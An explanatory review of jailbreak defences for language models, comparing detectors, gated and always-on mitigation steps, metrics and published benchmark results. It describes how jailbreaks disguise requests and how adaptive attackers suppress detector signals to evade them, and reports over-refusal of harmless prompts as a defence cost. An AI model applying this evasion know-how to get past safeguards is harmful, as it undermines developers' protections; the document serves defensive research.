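# Layered defences against jailbreaks: evaluating the detector and the mitigation step separately

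## Jailbreaks, detectors and mitigation steps

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks among the attacks that a system's own user makes directly through the prompt. Its glossary describes prompt injection as exploiting how an application combines untrusted text, such as a web page, with a prompt from a more trusted source. The victim of prompt injection can therefore be a user who asked for nothing improper.

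A harmless example illustrates how a jailbreak works. A sauce maker trains its chatbot never to reveal the recipe for its house sauce, and the chatbot refuses when a user asks for it. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which an old cook teaches an apprentice to make the sauce, and the chatbot writes the scene, including the quantities of each ingredient.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats a common explanation of why jailbreaks work. Training a model to follow instructions can conflict with training it to refuse. Safety training also covers a narrower range of text than the general training that precedes it, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form but not have been trained to refuse it.

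Training a model to refuse harmful requests already provides one layer of defence. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) put 100 harmful requests to several models, with up to 36 tries at each request. When they asked plainly, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 8 of the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 6. With the most effective disguise they tested, the counts rose to 98 for GPT-4o and 60 for Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the rest of the defence has to deal with the additional harmful answers that disguises produce.

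More training closes some of this gap, but tuning on safety data can also make a model refuse harmless requests (*GUARD-SLM*, 2026), and developers have to keep updating the training as attacks change (*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, 2026). So developers also put other components around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside model alignment.

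### Where a defence can act

An external defence can work on the prompt before the model reads it, inside the model while it generates, or on the response before the user gets it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort several dozen published "guardrails" this way. (Luo and Han cut the same pipeline into six stages, with training as the first.)

Checking the prompt can stop an attack before the model does any computation on it. The simplest checks measure perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. They catch prompts that contain strings of gibberish, but little else. Better checks use a trained classifier, or a second language model that infers what the user wants. All of them have trouble with prompts that seem innocent on the surface, like the scene with the old cook.

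A defence inside the model uses the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. This requires access to the model's internals. The developer has this access, as does anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet does not.

Checking the response has one advantage: a successful jailbreak has to end in harmful output, however cleverly the attacker disguised the request. The check usually adds delay, because it needs some of the response to work on. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also points out that where the model can act through tools, an output check cannot undo an action the model has already taken.

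### One request through two systems

Hong and colleagues divide defences by purpose as well as by place, and the two purposes are detection and mitigation. A detector flags a prompt, a response or an internal state of the model if it looks like a jailbreak. A mitigation step changes the system's answer to make it safe, which does not include withholding the answer.

Researchers draw the line between detection and mitigation in different places. Hong and colleagues class output filters as mitigation, even though such a filter may only replace the answer with a stock refusal. Zhang and colleagues treat filtering as part of detection and reserve "mitigation" for steering a model that has already accepted the prompt. Their usage is more convenient for measurement, because a stock refusal is always safe and leaves nothing to test after detection, while a steered answer may still be unsafe.

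Suppose a system with only a detector receives the request for the scene with the old cook, and the detector gives it a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system's designers have set the threshold at 0.70, so the detector flags the request and the user receives a fixed sentence such as "I can't help with that." This is a hard block, and any answer the model may have written never leaves the system. If the score had been 0.55, the detector would not have flagged the request, and whether the user got the recipe would have depended on the model's trained refusals.

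With a mitigation step added, the same prompt still scores 0.83 and is flagged, but the flag now switches on a component that pushes the model's internal state towards refusal while it writes. (Other options include sending the request to a weaker model or leaving the mitigation step on for every user.) The user then receives the model's output, which might be a refusal or a scene in which the cook doesn't reveal the quantities. If the push was too weak, the output might be the full recipe, even though the detector flagged the prompt correctly.

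The detector-only system cannot fail in that way, but it may also flag a request from a drama student who wants a kitchen scene and has no interest in the sauce. The student would then get only the fixed sentence, whereas the system with a mitigation step might still provide a usable scene.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a tester sends a detector 100 jailbreak prompts and 200 harmless ones. These counts are invented:

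| | Detector raises a flag | Detector raises no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 jailbreak prompts | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| 200 harmless prompts | 10 false alarms | 190 correct passes |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of jailbreak prompts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the detector flags, here 10 of 200, or 5%.

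Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much without the other, because most detectors produce a score and somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging a prompt. With a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 90 of the jailbreaks but raise 30 false alarms. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Researchers therefore usually fix one rate and report the other. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran 200 harmless prompts through each detector they attacked and set its threshold so that it flagged ten of them (5%).

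A guardrail's false-alarm rate depends a good deal on which harmless prompts the tester picks. Some prompts, such as a request for a bomb-shaped cake, contain an alarming word but ask for nothing alarming. Zhang and colleagues call these "pseudo-malicious". Wang and colleagues tested guardrails on 1,000 such prompts, and the one with the most false alarms flagged 22.1% of them. No guardrail flagged more than 8.3% of 805 ordinary requests.

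Over-refusal includes all harmless requests that go unanswered, whether a detector blocks them or the model refuses them. If the detector above blocks 10 of 200 harmless requests and the model refuses 6 of the other 190, the over-refusal rate is 16 in 200, or 8%. The detector's false positives account for 5 of those 8 percentage points.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer reaching the user, with the system under test in place. Suppose the detector catches 80 of 100 jailbreaks and the system hard-blocks them. If the model refuses 12 of the 20 that the detector missed and answers the other 8, the attack success rate is 8%.

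Papers define attack success rate inconsistently. Luo and Han set out several rival definitions, and the differences between them are large. If an attacker makes 5 attempts at each of 10 harmful goals, and succeeds exactly once on 4 of the goals and never on the others, the success rate is 8% when counted by attempts (4 of 50) but 40% when counted by goals achieved at least once (4 of 10).

A grader, which can be a person but is now usually another language model, also has to judge whether each answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. If 8 answers in the invented test scored 5 and another 4 scored 4, a laxer grader that also accepted a 4 would raise the success rate from 8% to 12% for the same outputs. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) regraded the same attack outputs with different graders and found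 that the measured success changed substantially. One defence that Hong and colleagues tested appeared to help or to hurt depending on the grader.

### Hidden states, directions and the adaptive attacker

Several detectors and mitigation steps in the research literature work inside the model and rely on one idea from geometry. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, typically thousands long, called a hidden state or activation.

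Each hidden state is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. Prompts that have something in common often produce nearby points, and an arrow from one cluster of points to another is a direction. A researcher can get a direction for refusal by averaging the hidden states from a batch of prompts that the model refuses, then subtracting the average from a batch that it answers.

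A detector called HiddenDetect, which Zhang and colleagues describe, compares a prompt's hidden state *h* with a refusal direction *r* of this general kind. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*h*, *r*) = (*h* · *r*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*r*‖)

The cosine similarity between a hidden state and *r* equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a simple example, each hidden state has only two numbers, *r* is (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.7. A prompt with the hidden state (4, 3) scores 4/5, or 0.8, so the detector flags it. A prompt with the hidden state (3, 4) scores 0.6 and passes.

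A mitigation step can use the same vector, *r*. Adding twice *r* to the state (3, 4) gives (5, 4), whose cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.78. Researchers call this steering, and they have to test by experiment whether it makes the model refuse.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or can probe it, and adjusts to it. If the detector in the table catches 80 of 100 jailbreaks from a public collection, and an attacker reworks those 100 until only 5 raise a flag, its detection rate against that attacker is 5%, not 80%. Zhang and colleagues actually tested HiddenDetect this way, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and the detector. The detection rate dropped to nearly zero. They reported that 78% of attempts on the open model Llama 2, and 90% on another, Vicuna, both drew a harmful answer and escaped detection. Their own detector, which follows a prompt's neighbours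 from layer to layer instead of checking one fixed direction, still caught 85% of the attacks they built against it.

### The trouble with a single attack success rate

Most published figures describe a whole system. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in the November 2026 reports. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attack costs, and found that two of four leading models each broke for under $300. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) ranks models on refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones, but it tests closed models through the developer's own service and open models without any safety classifier. A difference between two scores could therefore come from the models or from the systems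 around them.

Such figures may be enough for someone choosing a system to buy, but they can badly mislead someone who has to build or repair one. Wang and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and ran nine kinds of attack. The average attack success rate was 23.9% with the filter and 23.7% without it. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the filter stopped three attacks in four, but it let through every prompt from eight of the attacks and 62% of those from the ninth. Nearly all the protection came from the model's trained refusals.

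Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, did better on average in the same tests, but it failed completely in two of them. It let through all 315 harmful requests in Bengali, where the attack success rate was 4.4%, and every attempt in an attack that adapts over a long conversation, where the rate was 91%. Both rates equal those of the undefended model. The Bengali rate was low because the model itself refused most of the requests. Anyone who switched to a model with weaker Bengali refusals would discover the detector's failure only once people were using the system.

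A jailbreak can succeed because the detector misses it or because the mitigation step fails, and the overall attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, two systems might both have an attack success rate of 10% and use a model that answers every jailbreak unless the mitigation step prevents it. In system A, the detector flags 98 of 100 jailbreaks, and the mitigation step fails on 8 of those. In system B, the detector flags 90, and the mitigation step handles all of them. A perfect detector would lower the rate to 8% at best in system A, but could lower it to zero in system B.

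## Choosing what happens after a prompt is flagged

A detector only flags prompts, so the developer has to decide what happens next. There are six main designs, some of which can also run on every request without a detector.

| Design | Delay and computation | Access needed | A harmless user flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Little beyond the detector itself | Prompt or response | Gets a fixed refusal |
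| Rewriting the prompt | From a few extra words to several extra model calls | Prompt | Gets an answer, perhaps to a slightly different question |
| Steering activations or decoding | Small while the model runs, plus preparation beforehand | Hidden states or next-token probabilities | Gets a refusal or a more guarded answer |
| Rewriting the response | A second round of writing, after the first has finished | Response | Gets an edited answer that may have lost useful parts |
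| Fallback | Little delay, but a second model has to be running | A second model | Gets a weaker answer |
| Human or account-level review | Minutes to days | Logs and account records | Waits, or meets stricter filters later |

A hard block can add almost no delay. When Luo and Han put two classifiers in front of Llama 3 8B, the average response time fell by 0.02 seconds, presumably because a blocked request needs no answer. Most of the delay comes from the detector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested guardrails for simulated household robots and found that purely rule-based checks added almost no delay, fine-tuned classifiers added a modest amount, and checks that called a large language model added the most.

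There are very different ways to rewrite a flagged prompt. The simplest is to add a sentence reminding the model to behave responsibly. Another is paraphrasing, where a model restates the request in plain words to try to remove any disguise. This could strip the play from the request for the sauce recipe, but it could also remove what the drama student wanted from the scene.

Steering has the strictest access requirements, but it can need little preparation. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, 50 jailbreak samples and 50 refused ones were enough to compute the steering direction. Steering can also offer more than a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards both refusal and a constructive alternative, which would be kinder to a student flagged by mistake.

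Rewriting the response works with closed models, but the user has to wait for the first answer and then the corrected one. A robot's guardrail can similarly send a rejected plan back to the planner with the reason for the rejection. This may save a legitimate task that a hard block would have ended, but it takes longer, and the planner may still settle on an unsafe plan after several attempts.

A fallback sends a flagged request to a weaker model, so a harmless user still gets a real answer. Anthropic does this for some flagged requests. The protection depends on how much less capable the weaker model is. A jailbreak may work on that model too, so the builder has to show that the model cannot give much dangerous help even when jailbroken.

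Human review is too slow for most conversations unless the system holds back the answer until the review is done. Account-level measures work over a longer period by making further attempts harder for someone who keeps trying. Luo and Han mention that Anthropic may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. Such measures also complicate testing, because a tester's hundredth attack may meet a different defence from the first.

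### Five defences on the same model

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 defences on the same two small models, which makes the designs easier to compare. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The jailbreak column averages results from nine kinds of attack on 50 harmful requests. The over-refusal figures come from 250 prompts in the XSTest test set that sound dangerous but are harmless.

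| Defence | What it does | Jailbreak success | Over-refusal | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.6 |
| Self-Reminder | Adds a safety reminder to the prompt | 6.4% | 22.0% | 14.7 |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the prompt | 0.7% | 33.2% | 41.5 |
| SafeDecoding | Steers the choice of each token | 17.6% | 6.4% | 14.6 |
| Aligner | Rewrites the response | 4.2% | 16.4% | 93.5 |
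| Prompt Guard | Blocks flagged prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% | 14.2 |

Prompt Guard also blocked every harmless prompt, so its perfect score is worthless here. Luo and Han found that a detector of the same name lowered the quality of ordinary answers by only 0.8%. The difference may come from the version, the threshold or the test prompts, but a builder can't rely on either result without checking it.

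The two rewriting methods, Paraphrase and Aligner, look strong against jailbreaks but made Llama more likely to help with undisguised harmful requests. Mia and colleagues sent 200 such requests, and Llama gave harmful help on 2.5% of them with no defence, 6.5% with Paraphrase and 23.8% with Aligner. Perhaps a component that rewrites everything sometimes turns a sound refusal into an answer. A builder who tested Aligner only on jailbreaks would have missed this increase.

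The ranking is different on the other model, Qwen3.5-4B. SafeDecoding was nearly harmless on Llama but raised Qwen's over-refusal from 2.4% to 15.6%. Aligner barely changed Qwen's results on undisguised requests. SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt, was the slowest defence on Qwen, raising the average time per request from 72 seconds to 825.

### Gated or always-on

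Most of the defences in that table are always-on: they act on every request. A gated mitigation acts only on what the detector has flagged. For steering, the difference comes down to one factor in the equation:

*h′* = *h* + *g* · *α* · *v*

Here *h* is the hidden state, *v* is the refusal direction and *α* is the strength of the push. The gate *g* is 1 when the detector flags the prompt and 0 when it doesn't. In an always-on system, *g* is always 1.

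*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) reports that ordinary steering made models refuse all instructions, including harmless ones, which is the main reason for having a gate. Its method, CAST, compares the model's hidden state with a separate "condition vector" and steers only if the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST makes this check only while the model is reading the prompt, which limits the extra computation. If the prompt is flagged, CAST applies steering to every token of the answer.

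*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses the same arrangement on models with a different internal architecture. A simple classifier reads the hidden state once per prompt, and a separately computed direction steers the model. The gated steering cut the attack success rate from 22% to 6% in a test of 100 prompts, where an optimiser had tailored the attack to each prompt.

A gate can fail badly on harmless requests its designers didn't think of. *AlphaSteer* (2025) ran CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, and every model tested scored 0%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the condition values for the maths problems fell mostly in the region that triggers refusal, so CAST treated the problems as harmful. A strong push towards refusal leaves a wrongly flagged user no better off than a hard block does. Gating therefore reduces the harm of false alarms only if the mitigation step can still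 produce a useful answer.

AlphaSteer's own method applies the mitigation to every prompt instead of switching it on and off. It learns a push that depends on the hidden state, with a mathematical constraint that keeps the push close to zero for harmless prompts. Whether it leaves the right prompts alone still depends on the harmless examples used to train it.

Always-on mitigation also covers jailbreaks that the detector misses, which a gated step can't do however good it is. But it can make the model refuse more harmless prompts. Self-Reminder raised over-refusal by 14 percentage points in the tests on Llama. If it ran only on flagged prompts, and the detector flagged 5% of the same harmless prompts, it could add at most 5 points. The real figure might be close to 5, because the harmless prompts that trip a detector are often the same ones that an overcautious model refuses.

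A fair comparison of always-on and gated mitigation changes only the gate. *PatchBench* (2026) does this, using the same refusal vector at the same strength in both versions. *JBShield*, by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), is another gated design.

### Defences that refuse more and defences that discriminate better

Some mitigation steps need a gate more than others do. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, looked at 28 defences and combinations of defences on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images and text. They asked the model whether it would comply with or refuse each query, and read off the probability it gave to refusing. They then measured how far each defence moved the average:

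mean shift = average refusal probability with the defence − average without it

Long and colleagues calculated this separately for harmful and harmless queries, and also measured how far apart the two groups' probabilities were. Suppose a defence raises the average for harmful queries from 0.3 to 0.6 and for harmless ones from 0.1 to 0.4. Both averages have risen by 0.3, so the model is no better at telling the two groups apart. They call this a "safety shift". If the harmless average had stayed at 0.1, the gap would have grown, which they call "harmfulness discrimination".

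Safety reminders, training on safety data and changes to decoding mostly produced a safety shift. Rewriting the query, for instance by having the model work out the user's intention, mostly improved discrimination. Adding random noise to the text or image had little effect on either.

Combining two shifting defences made the model much safer but also made it answer fewer harmless queries, and the size of that drop depended on the type of harmless query. On one test set, the smaller LLaVA model with no defence blocked 6% of harmful queries and answered 98% of harmless ones. With both safety training and a worked example of refusal, it blocked 60% and answered 90%. On MOSSBench, whose harmless queries look suspicious, the same two defences raised blocking from 14% to 65% but cut answers to harmless queries from 97% to 77%.

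Long and colleagues recommend pairing a shifting defence with a discriminating one to better balance blocking harmful queries against answering harmless ones, but the evidence is mixed. On the first test set, adding intention analysis to a safety reminder raised the share of harmful queries blocked from 12% to 36% without reducing answers to harmless ones. On MOSSBench, it raised blocking from 32% to 51%, but answers to harmless queries fell from 96% to 86%. Intention analysis alone blocked only 7% of harmful queries on the first set, barely more than with no defence.

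They left out external detectors, so they didn't test the effect of applying a defence only to flagged prompts. Still, a defence that makes the model refuse more of everything seems suited to that use. A defence that helps the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones can stay on all the time with less disruption to harmless users, though on these figures it won't stop many jailbreaks by itself.

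### Models that recognise an attack and answer it anyway

A model can sometimes serve as its own detector. In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on 500 prompts made with one jailbreak method. They asked each model whether each prompt was harmful, and separately let it respond as usual. Qwen 2.5 72B recognised all 500 as harmful but responded safely to only 21%. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.1 8B, which recognised 67% and responded safely to 53%.

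The breakdown by prompt is more useful to a builder than the totals. Llama flagged 26.4% of the prompts as harmful but answered them unsafely anyway. It failed to flag another 12.6% but still responded safely. Only 20.8% were both unflagged and answered unsafely. Blocking every prompt the model flagged would therefore have cut Llama's unsafe answers from about 47% to 21%, and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 79% to zero. However, every prompt in this test was a jailbreak, so the results don't show how many harmless requests such a block would stop.

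Ding and colleagues chose a different remedy, SAGE, which adds instructions to every request. The model must look for harmful content, check for harmful tasks hidden inside innocent ones, and refuse with a reason if it finds any. Otherwise it should help. SAGE needs only one call to the model and no access to its internals.

In tests on seven jailbreak methods and two sets of plain harmful requests, SAGE cut the average attack success rate from 74% to 5% on Gemma 2, from 67% to 1% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 57% to 1% on Llama 3.1 8B. It took between 4 and 7 seconds per request on these models, while a rival method that has the model re-examine its own answer took 12 to 27. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, dropped by one to three points. The helpfulness tests used exam questions, maths problems and general instructions, so they give little evidence of how SAGE would treat the drama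 student.

To see which instructions mattered, Ding and colleagues removed parts of them and reran two of the attacks. On Gemma 2, the success rate rose from 0% to 84% without the instructions for analysing the request, and to 87% without those for responding to it. The 87% figure is probably too high, because the success rate counts any answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase. For one of the attacks, a separate grader gave those answers an average harm score of only 1.16 out of 5, where 1 means harmless. The other attack did produce harmful answers, with an average score of 2.94.

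SAGE adds instructions to every prompt, asking the model to judge whether the request is harmful and to refuse if it is. The model doesn't have to write out its verdict, so when a jailbreak succeeds, the builder can't tell whether the model missed the attack or recognised it and answered anyway.

### Checks before and after the model

Many systems check both the prompt and the response. Alhetelah's 2026 master's thesis from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, *A Hybrid Framework for Detecting and Mitigating Jailbreak Attacks*, compares an input stage, an output stage and the two together. The input stage analyses the user's intention before the model answers. At the output stage, a guard model judges the response, and the system can reject or rewrite an unsafe one. The test set was JailBreakV-28K, which contains about 28,000 jailbreak attempts.

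Every version lowered the attack success rate. The output stage did better than the input stage, and the combination did best on every model, with relative reductions of up to about 99%. A 99% reduction from a success rate of 50% would leave 0.5%. The output stage can either reject or rewrite, so the overall rate doesn't measure how well the rewriting works.

The input stage may have performed worse partly because of the method used. Zhang, Ding and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, and later tests of it gave different results. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mia and colleagues found that it cut the jailbreak success rate from 34% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose to 32.4%. Ding and colleagues tested it on the same model with a different mix of attacks, and the success rate fell only from 57% to 23%.

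Luo and Han's results are also evidence that checking responses isn't always better than checking prompts. The same guard model, WildGuard, cut attack success by 79.9% when it checked prompts and by 70.8% when it checked responses.

In their tests, a pair of input guards cut attack success by 82.3%, a pair of output guards cut it by 83.7%, and the two pairs together cut it by 94.6%. If the pairs missed attacks independently, the combined figure would be about 97%, so attacks that get past one pair seem more likely to get past the other. The combination added 0.48 seconds per response. Adding a prompt-rewriting step and a third output guard raised the reduction to 97.4% and the delay to 2.16 seconds.

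These systems also blocked more harmless requests. On two newer models, the combinations of input and output checks rejected 7.2% to 8.0% of the XSTest prompts, while a lighter system with only two input classifiers rejected 1.2%. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, so the results don't show how well the guards withstand attacks designed to bypass them.

### A cheap filter at the front

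A builder using several checks can put the one that needs the least compute first, so that the more demanding ones have less to process. Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, built a filter that needs no language model. It gives each word or phrase in a prompt a weight, which is higher if the term is rare in the whole collection, and a linear classifier then classifies the prompt as harmless or hostile. They gathered 30,937 prompts, trained on over 28,000 of them and kept more than 2,000 for testing.

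The filter classified 93.4% of prompts correctly, but it wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones, and a hard block would refuse all of these. Rao and colleagues defined harmless prompts as the positive class, so their "sensitivity" of 87.0% is the share of harmless prompts that the filter let through, and their "specificity" of 96.5% is the share of attacks that it caught. They misread the specificity as showing that the filter rarely blocks harmless prompts.

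They then sent 1,456 attacks through several versions of the pipeline. The version that combined the new filter with a database of known attacks and two other classifiers blocked 1,405. The other 51 reached the open model gpt-oss-20b, and none succeeded. Without the new filter, 719 attacks reached the model and 15 succeeded.

The filter stopped hundreds of extra prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway. Across all 1,456 attempts, it lowered the success rate from 1.0% to zero. If the 51 attacks that got through had succeeded as often as attacks did without the filter, about one would have worked, so the zero may be partly luck. For this model and these attacks, a 13% false positive rate seems high for so little benefit. It might be justified for a model with weaker refusals.

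The claimed gain in speed needs the same care. Rao and colleagues report an average of 47 seconds for the pipeline with their filter and 450 seconds for one containing ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. The version with neither took 30 seconds, so the gain comes from leaving out ShieldGemma.

### An earlier pairing, for images

Researchers working on image classifiers had paired a detector with a mitigation step several years earlier. They were defending against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. In 2017 Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published MagNet, which used autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce ordinary images. Its detector rejected images that differed too much from ordinary ones. A "reformer" then passed each remaining image through an autoencoder to bring it closer to normal before classification. The reformer was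 meant to handle alterations too small for the detector to catch, whereas a gated mitigation acts only on inputs the detector has flagged. Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner trained their own copies of the defence and built images that defeated them. The same images also defeated the original MagNet, with alterations only slightly larger than before.

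## What an attacker must achieve against each design

An attack on an undefended model succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer. Against a hard block, it succeeds only if the detector also fails to flag the attempt. Wang and colleagues define success against a guardrail this way.

Gated mitigation gives the attacker two routes. One is the same as for a hard block: go unflagged and get a harmful answer. The other is to be flagged and get a harmful answer despite the mitigation. Because the detector either flags a prompt or doesn't, no attempt can use both routes, so their probabilities add up:

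P(success) = P(unflagged and harmful) + P(flagged and harmful despite mitigation)

With always-on mitigation, every attempt goes through the mitigation step, so an attacker must get a harmful answer despite it. If the system also has a hard block, the attempt must go unflagged as well.

### The same 1,000 prompts through every design

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 jailbreak prompts and the detector flags 900 of them. Without mitigation, 80 of the 100 it misses get a harmful answer. Of the prompts the mitigation step handles, 5% still get a harmful answer.

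| Design | An attempt succeeds if it is | Successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | harmful | 800 |
| Hard block | unflagged and harmful | 80 |
| Gated mitigation | unflagged and harmful, or flagged and harmful despite mitigation | 80 + 45 = 125 |
| Always-on mitigation alone | harmful despite mitigation | 50 |
| Always-on mitigation with a hard block | unflagged and harmful despite mitigation | 5 |

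The figure of 800 in the table is correct only if the flagged prompts would have worked as often as the missed ones. Both always-on rows depend on the mitigation step also failing on 5% of the prompts the detector misses. The real rate may be higher, especially if the detector and the mitigation step rely on the same direction in the model's hidden states. If the step failed on 30% of the missed prompts, the figure in the last row would be 30.

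It's tempting to multiply the detector's miss rate by the mitigation step's failure rate, which gives 10% × 5% = 0.5%. That is the right calculation for the last row, where the missed prompts still have to get through the mitigation. In the gated design they never meet it. The correct calculation is a weighted average:

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.5%

The true rate is 25 times the rate that multiplying gives. The average also shows how much improving each component could help. A perfect mitigation step would still leave a rate of 8%, from prompts the detector misses, and a perfect detector would leave 5%, from the mitigation step's failures.

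The 80% has to come from the missed prompts, because a detector may mostly catch attacks that would have failed anyway. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested several safeguards on Llama 2 with 800 attack prompts. A classifier that reads the model's hidden states blocked 514 of them, but hardly any of those would have worked. A simple check for unusual tokens blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

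The same separation helps explain differences between models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked several Claude models with an automated search. The search succeeded on 8.5% of harmful requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5. However, Opus 4.8 gave some response to 91% of the attempts and Fable 5 to only 56%. Among the prompts each model answered, the success rate was 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Fable 5's advantage against this attack came mostly from declining to answer more often.

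### What a softer step costs and what it buys

A mitigation step that runs only when the detector flags a prompt can't stop a jailbreak the detector misses, but a check on the response can. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that, on the open model ChatGLM3-6B, its input check detected 93.1% of jailbreaks, and its input and output checks together detected 93.9%. The output check caught only about one in nine of the jailbreaks that the input check missed. The model may have refused some of the others, leaving no harmful response for the output check to detect.

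If the detector and threshold stay the same, replacing a hard block with a gated step can only add ways for an attacker to succeed. The 80 successful attacks among the missed prompts would still succeed, and so would any flagged prompts that get past the mitigation step. Even if the detector flagged 999 of the 1,000 prompts, about one attack would succeed against the hard block and about 51 against the gated design.

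The softer step handles false alarms better. Suppose the detector also flags 200 of 10,000 harmless requests. A hard block refuses all 200, while a mitigation step might give 150 of those users a usable answer. Whether this is worth 45 more successful attacks per 1,000 attempts depends on how common attacks are and how much damage a successful one can do. The trade-off looks much worse if attackers are seeking help with a weapon than if they want the house sauce recipe.

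A builder can use some of that benefit to lower the detector's threshold, since each false alarm now does less harm. In the example, the gated design allows 80 successful attacks, the same as the original hard block, once the detector flags 960 of the 1,000 attacks. If 80% of the 40 missed prompts succeed, that accounts for 32, and the mitigation step fails on 48 of the 960 flagged prompts. A hard block at the new threshold would let through only the 32, but it would also refuse every extra harmless request that the lower threshold flags.

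A system can also use two thresholds, blocking prompts with high scores and applying the mitigation step to those with middling scores. If 700 of the 900 flagged prompts score high enough to be blocked, the mitigation step handles the other 200 and fails on 10. This reduces the total number of successful attacks from 125 to 90. Harmless requests with middling scores still get an answer.

### Rules for combining signals

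Many detectors combine two or more signals, and the rule for combining them changes what the attacker has to do. Suppose two signals each catch 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests, and that their errors are independent, which they often aren't.

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | To go unflagged, the attacker must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only if both signals fire | 81% | 0.25% | suppress either signal |
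| Flag if any signal fires | 99% | 9.75% | suppress both signals |

Requiring both signals nearly eliminates false alarms, but an adaptive attacker can pick whichever signal is easier to suppress. JBShield also requires two signals, and Derya and Sunar (2026) defeated it in *Revisiting JBShield* by suppressing just one.

A detector that flags a request when any one of its signals fires forces the attacker to avoid all of them, but the false alarms add up. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, address this by dividing a fixed false-alarm allowance between three signals. If the whole detector may flag 3% of harmless requests, each signal gets a threshold at which it flags 1%. The total can't exceed 3% on those requests, however the errors overlap. However, the stricter thresholds make each signal miss more attacks.

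Bach and colleagues tested three signals for detecting attacks on models that write an answer by filling in a masked text over many steps. One signal measures how strongly the model leans towards refusal before it has written anything, and the other two track how quickly its predictions change. They measured how well the signals ranked attacks above harmless prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one kind of attack on the model Dream-7B, two of the signals together scored only 0.41, and adding the third raised this to 0.95. On LLaDA-8B, though, the combination scored 0.83 at spotting undisguised harmful requests, against 0.94 for the best single signal, so an extra signal can also add noise.

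Using many layers can cause an intolerable number of false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around the open model Vicuna, any one of which could stop a request, and sent it 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The model refused 8 on its own, 39 with only the most cautious safeguard added, and 83 with all seven.

Requiring two flags can be a reasonable way to save computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and a more compute-intensive one examines only those the first has flagged. The system blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so an attacker who gets past the first has got past the whole detector. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to pass about 10% of traffic to the second, which would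 be far too much if every flag meant a refusal.

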